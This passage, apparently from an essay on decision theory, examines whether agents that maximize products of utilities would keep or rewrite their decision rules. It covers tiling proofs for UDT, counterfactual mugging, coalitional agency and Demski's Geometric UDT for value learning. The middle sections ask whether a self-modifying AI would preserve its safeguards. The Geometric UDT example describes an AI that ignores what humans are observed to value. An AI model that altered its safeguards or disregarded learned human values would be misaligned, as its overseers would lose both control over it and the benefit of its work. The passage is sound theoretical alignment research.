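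An agent that multiplies scores within each outcome and maximizes the expected product would keep its rule, because any other rule would lead to choices with an equal or lower expected product. The same is true of a Kelly bettor whose wealth stays positive. This assumes that the agent's scores and zero points stay fixed, and that nobody rewards it for having a different rule.

If the components are people, however, they might want to replace the rule even though the agent would not. The agent sometimes chooses a certain outcome over a coin flip that is better for both people, so both would prefer a rule that chose the flip. No weighted sum with positive weights could reproduce the agent's choice, because every such sum ranks the flip higher.

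An agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities and chooses its whole policy once would gain nothing from a new rule. It has already picked the policy with the highest product, so a different rule could at best lead to the same policy. But it could hand its decisions to an additive successor, along with the supporting weights and a plan for breaking ties, without changing its behavior. The successor's job would be easier because it could evaluate each decision without considering possibilities that are no longer open.

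By contrast, a couple that bargains again after every observation foresees that it will abandon Atlanta for Boston if Bob's job falls through. Before learning about the job, it would want to commit to not switching, and would accept a loss of up to about 0.006 in each person's utility to do so. If it could rewrite its rule without any loss, it would adopt the weights 1.19 and 3.03, or simply a rule against moving to Boston.

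The result depends on when the couple can rewrite its rule. If it could do so only after the job had fallen through, it would fix the weights at 2 and 3.33 and move to Boston. Reflection leads this agent to settle on a policy, but it chooses that policy from the viewpoint it has at the time.

| Agent | Would it keep its rule? | Could an additive agent replace it without changing its choices? |
|---|---|---|
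| Maximizes the expected product of outcome scores | Yes | Not in general |
| Maximizes the product of expected utilities and settles its policy once | Yes, or it could switch at no loss | Yes, with the right weights and a plan for ties |
| Maximizes the product of expected utilities afresh after each observation | No, it would want to bind itself | Not with fixed weights |

### Proofs that an agent would not change itself

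Earlier research on whether agents would preserve their own properties mainly concerned agents that reason by logical proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They want to know whether an AI system that could modify itself would keep its safeguards. They also treat tiling as a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another one is in a sense inconsistent.

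An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that considers only what is still possible after heads refuses, because paying can then only lose it money. An agent that follows UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

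One of the theorems concerns a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy all at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behavior, not on how it reaches its decisions. For every policy with self-modification, there is then an equally good one that produces the same behavior without it.

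This proof does not depend on the agent averaging its utilities. It requires only a ranking of policies that gives the same value to any two with the same behavior, so it also applies to an agent that settles its policy once by maximizing a product of expected utilities. The proof does not rule out modifications that make no difference, so it allows such an agent to replace itself with an additive one. The assumption that policies with the same outward behavior have the same value matters, because if potential partners trusted only agents with fixed weights, an agent that multiplies would have a reason to switch.

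Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that works out its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. A realistic agent must do some of its thinking later, so it needs to trust choices it cannot yet predict. They therefore also study UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

An agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and it can't remember one choice when making the other. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now. The agent would gain by changing itself into one that chose its policy as a whole.

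Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for self-modification if they rule out such coordination failures. In the most detailed version, the agent knows that its future actions will follow from its decision rule, but not what those actions will be. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices to be at least as high as it would if it knew what they were. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the results mathematical sketches and consider the restrictions on self-modification severe.

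### Updateless agents and independence

Garrabrant faults utility theory for ignoring worlds that the agent has ruled out, and he holds that only updateless agents are stable under reflection. In his view, anyone persuaded by the usual argument for independence should by the same reasoning become an agent that updates, which would make them unstable under reflection. He also thinks AI systems that understand themselves well and can easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless.

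Even if he is right about updating, that doesn't show that a stable agent should violate independence. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying leads to a coin toss between losing $10 and gaining $100, while a policy of refusing leads to nothing either way. The two policies have no outcome in common, so the axiom does not apply, and ordinary expected utility favors paying. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* similarly argued that an agent that follows UDT still obeys independence when it ranks whole policies.

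Wei Dai said in the same discussion that the axiom's failures had helped inspire UDT. A few months before proposing the theory, he had argued that independence does not hold for uncertainty about one's own place in the world. When he wrote UDT down, he still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but labeled this a temporary placeholder. As far as he knows, nobody has found the right replacement.

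Garrabrant accepts that UDT as usually stated maximizes expected utility, but he observes that it doesn't have to. We could give the agent any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and have it choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The product of expected utilities gives such a ranking. In the same exchange, Vladimir Nesov added that an updateless agent makes a single decision, so it has no other decisions to be consistent with.

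If so, the agent need not be additive. But it is then hard to say what the dispute is about, because in any single decision, the choice that maximizes a product of expected utilities also maximizes a sum of them with the supporting weights. Apart from ties, the two rules differ only in what the agent would have chosen if its options had been different.

### Options that nobody planned for

That difference matters in practice when the agent's options change. The agent that divides ten hours between two values does best with a (5, 5) split, so it hands over to an additive successor that weights the values equally and plans to divide the time evenly. If an unforeseen tool then doubles what each hour achieves for the first value, the successor spends all ten hours on that value, for utilities of (20, 0). An agent that maximized the product again with the new options would still spend five hours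 on each value and get (10, 5).

The result would have been lopsided even if the agent had planned ahead. Suppose the agent had foreseen a 40 percent chance that the tool would arrive. Its best policy would have been to spend all ten hours on the first value if the tool arrived and all ten on the second if it did not. The expected utilities are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 10 = 6, with a product of 48. Dividing the time evenly in both cases gives 7 and 5, with a product of 35. Under the best policy, the second value gets no hours when the tool arrives, but in return it gets all ten when the tool does not. If nobody foresees the tool, the second value loses its hours and gets nothing in return.

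The agent could instead ask which policy it would have chosen if it had thought of the tool earlier, as Garrabrant's couple does after the funding for Bob's job disappears. The answer depends on how likely it would have thought the tool was. For any probability up to 50 percent, it should now spend all ten hours on the first value, and for a probability of 80 percent, it should spend 6.25 hours on it. But an agent that never considered the possibility never assigned it a probability.

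An agent with fixed weights is therefore stable, but it can neglect a value when something unexpected happens. Renegotiating protects an agent's values from surprises, but the agent will sometimes want to bind itself. An agent has good reason to fix its weights if it can foresee most of what it will face. If it expects many surprises, it has some reason to leave room for renegotiation, at least when its options change in ways it had not considered.

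The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a theory, called coalitional agency, in which intelligent agents are coalitions of this sort. He presents it as a step towards a single framework for how agents understand and influence the world, which would apply equally to parts of a mind, individuals and groups. He draws on several ideas related to geometric rationality, including ergodicity economics.

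One critic replied that a coalition that violates independence seems unstable, because its subagents could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything, which would make the coalition an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Ngo objected that a random leader is very inefficient. He conceded that coalitions can be unstable, as when countries fall into dictatorship, but argued that other countries tend to overtake the ones that do. He also agreed that the theory needs much more mathematical structure.

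Whether a random leader is inefficient depends on the options. If two subagents can have (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) or (0, 1), a random leader gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and both would prefer the compromise. If they are dividing ten hours, a random leader gives each an expected five hours, and no agreement is better for both. But the critic's conclusion does not require a leader, because the subagents could fix equal weights for a joint utility function, which would choose (0.7, 0.7) and satisfy every VNM axiom. The better argument for remaining a coalition is that subagents that fixed their weights could not renegotiate when new options appeared.

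### Geometric UDT

Demski's 2025 proposal, Geometric UDT, uses a product to choose a policy once. It addresses a conflict between updateless decision theory and value learning, the idea that an AI should learn what humans value by observing them. An agent that never updates might seem unable to learn anything about its goals.

In Demski's example, humans value either rainbows or puppies, and the builders of a very powerful AI give each possibility a 50 percent probability. The AI will be able to tell which is true within three seconds of starting up. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth nothing and filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

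Following the evidence has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. A UDT agent therefore learns what humans value, just as an updating agent would.

The conflict appears when a value also covers what happens in worlds other than the actual one. Demski calls such values nosy neighbors, a term he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. Someone who cares about patterns in an abstract mathematical system, wherever they occur, has values of this kind. A value that counts the puppies in a detailed simulation of another possible world would have a similar effect. If both hypotheses care about the other possible world as much as their own, the scores become:

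| Policy | Score if humans value rainbows | Score if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows whatever it observes. If humans in fact value puppies, the AI will know this within seconds and ignore it.

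Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as bargainers. Their fallback is the policy of an agent that updates, which here scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Geometric UDT then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback, so no hypothesis does worse, by its own standard, than if the builders had made an AI that updates. This rules out always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis's score would fall from 90 to 0. Demski also suggests using each hypothesis's probability as an exponent, which would make the result depend less on how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

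In this example, no policy is better than the fallback under both hypotheses, so the AI keeps the fallback. Making the opposite of what humans value has the same scores as learning, so the product does not even distinguish between the two.

A bargain is possible if the two worlds are better at producing different things. Suppose that the rainbow world could hold either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 180, and the puppy world either puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 200. If the AI makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, the rainbow hypothesis scores 200 instead of 100 and the puppy hypothesis scores 180 instead of 90. But whichever hypothesis is true, the AI fills the actual world with something that humans there do not want, and what they do want exists only in a non-actual world. That is a good outcome only if human values really are as nosy as the example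 assumes.

Demski says that his proposal is VNM-rational and that Garrabrant's rule is not. His argument relies on complete class theorems, which show that an efficient policy maximizes expected utility for some set of prior probabilities. This is the supporting-weights result with hypotheses in place of people. The agent acts as if it had replaced its honest probabilities with what Demski calls a fair prior. In the original example, the fair prior assigns about 47.4 percent to rainbows and 52.6 percent to puppies. All four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7, so the AI still needs a tie-breaking rule to make it follow the evidence.

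The contrast with Garrabrant is smaller than it sounds, because Demski's claim is about the policy the agent ends up with, while Garrabrant's is about how an agent ranks all possible lotteries. Alice and Bob's plan to fall back on Atlanta is also VNM-rational in Demski's sense. If Demski's agent had different options, its fair prior would usually change, just as the couple's weights do.

One commenter argued that making only rainbows is correct on Demski's assumptions, because rainbows are easier to make and there is no point in finding out which world is actual if it makes no difference under either hypothesis. Demski replied that this would be right if the 50 percent figures described what we care about. If they describe our uncertainty about our true values, he thinks we should prefer a policy that we know is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be.

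Demski's reply is too strong. Geometric UDT is at least as good as an AI that updates under every hypothesis. Compared with always making rainbows, it does better if humans value puppies (90 to 0) but worse if they value rainbows (100 to 200). It protects against the worst case but gives up some expected utility, and the commenter disputed whether that trade is worthwhile. In a draft posted with his reply, Demski acknowledged that wanting an AI to tie its values to ours seems to assume that our values are not nosy.

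Another commenter suggested a simpler fix: give the AI a local goal from the start, so that it tries to match its actions to the values it observes in its own world rather than satisfy one set of values across all possible worlds. With that goal, the table of scores goes back to the version in which ordinary UDT follows the evidence, and there is no conflict between the hypotheses for bargaining to resolve. Demski does not simply rule out nosy values, because human values may be nosy, and an AI with a purely local goal would then leave out part of what people care about.
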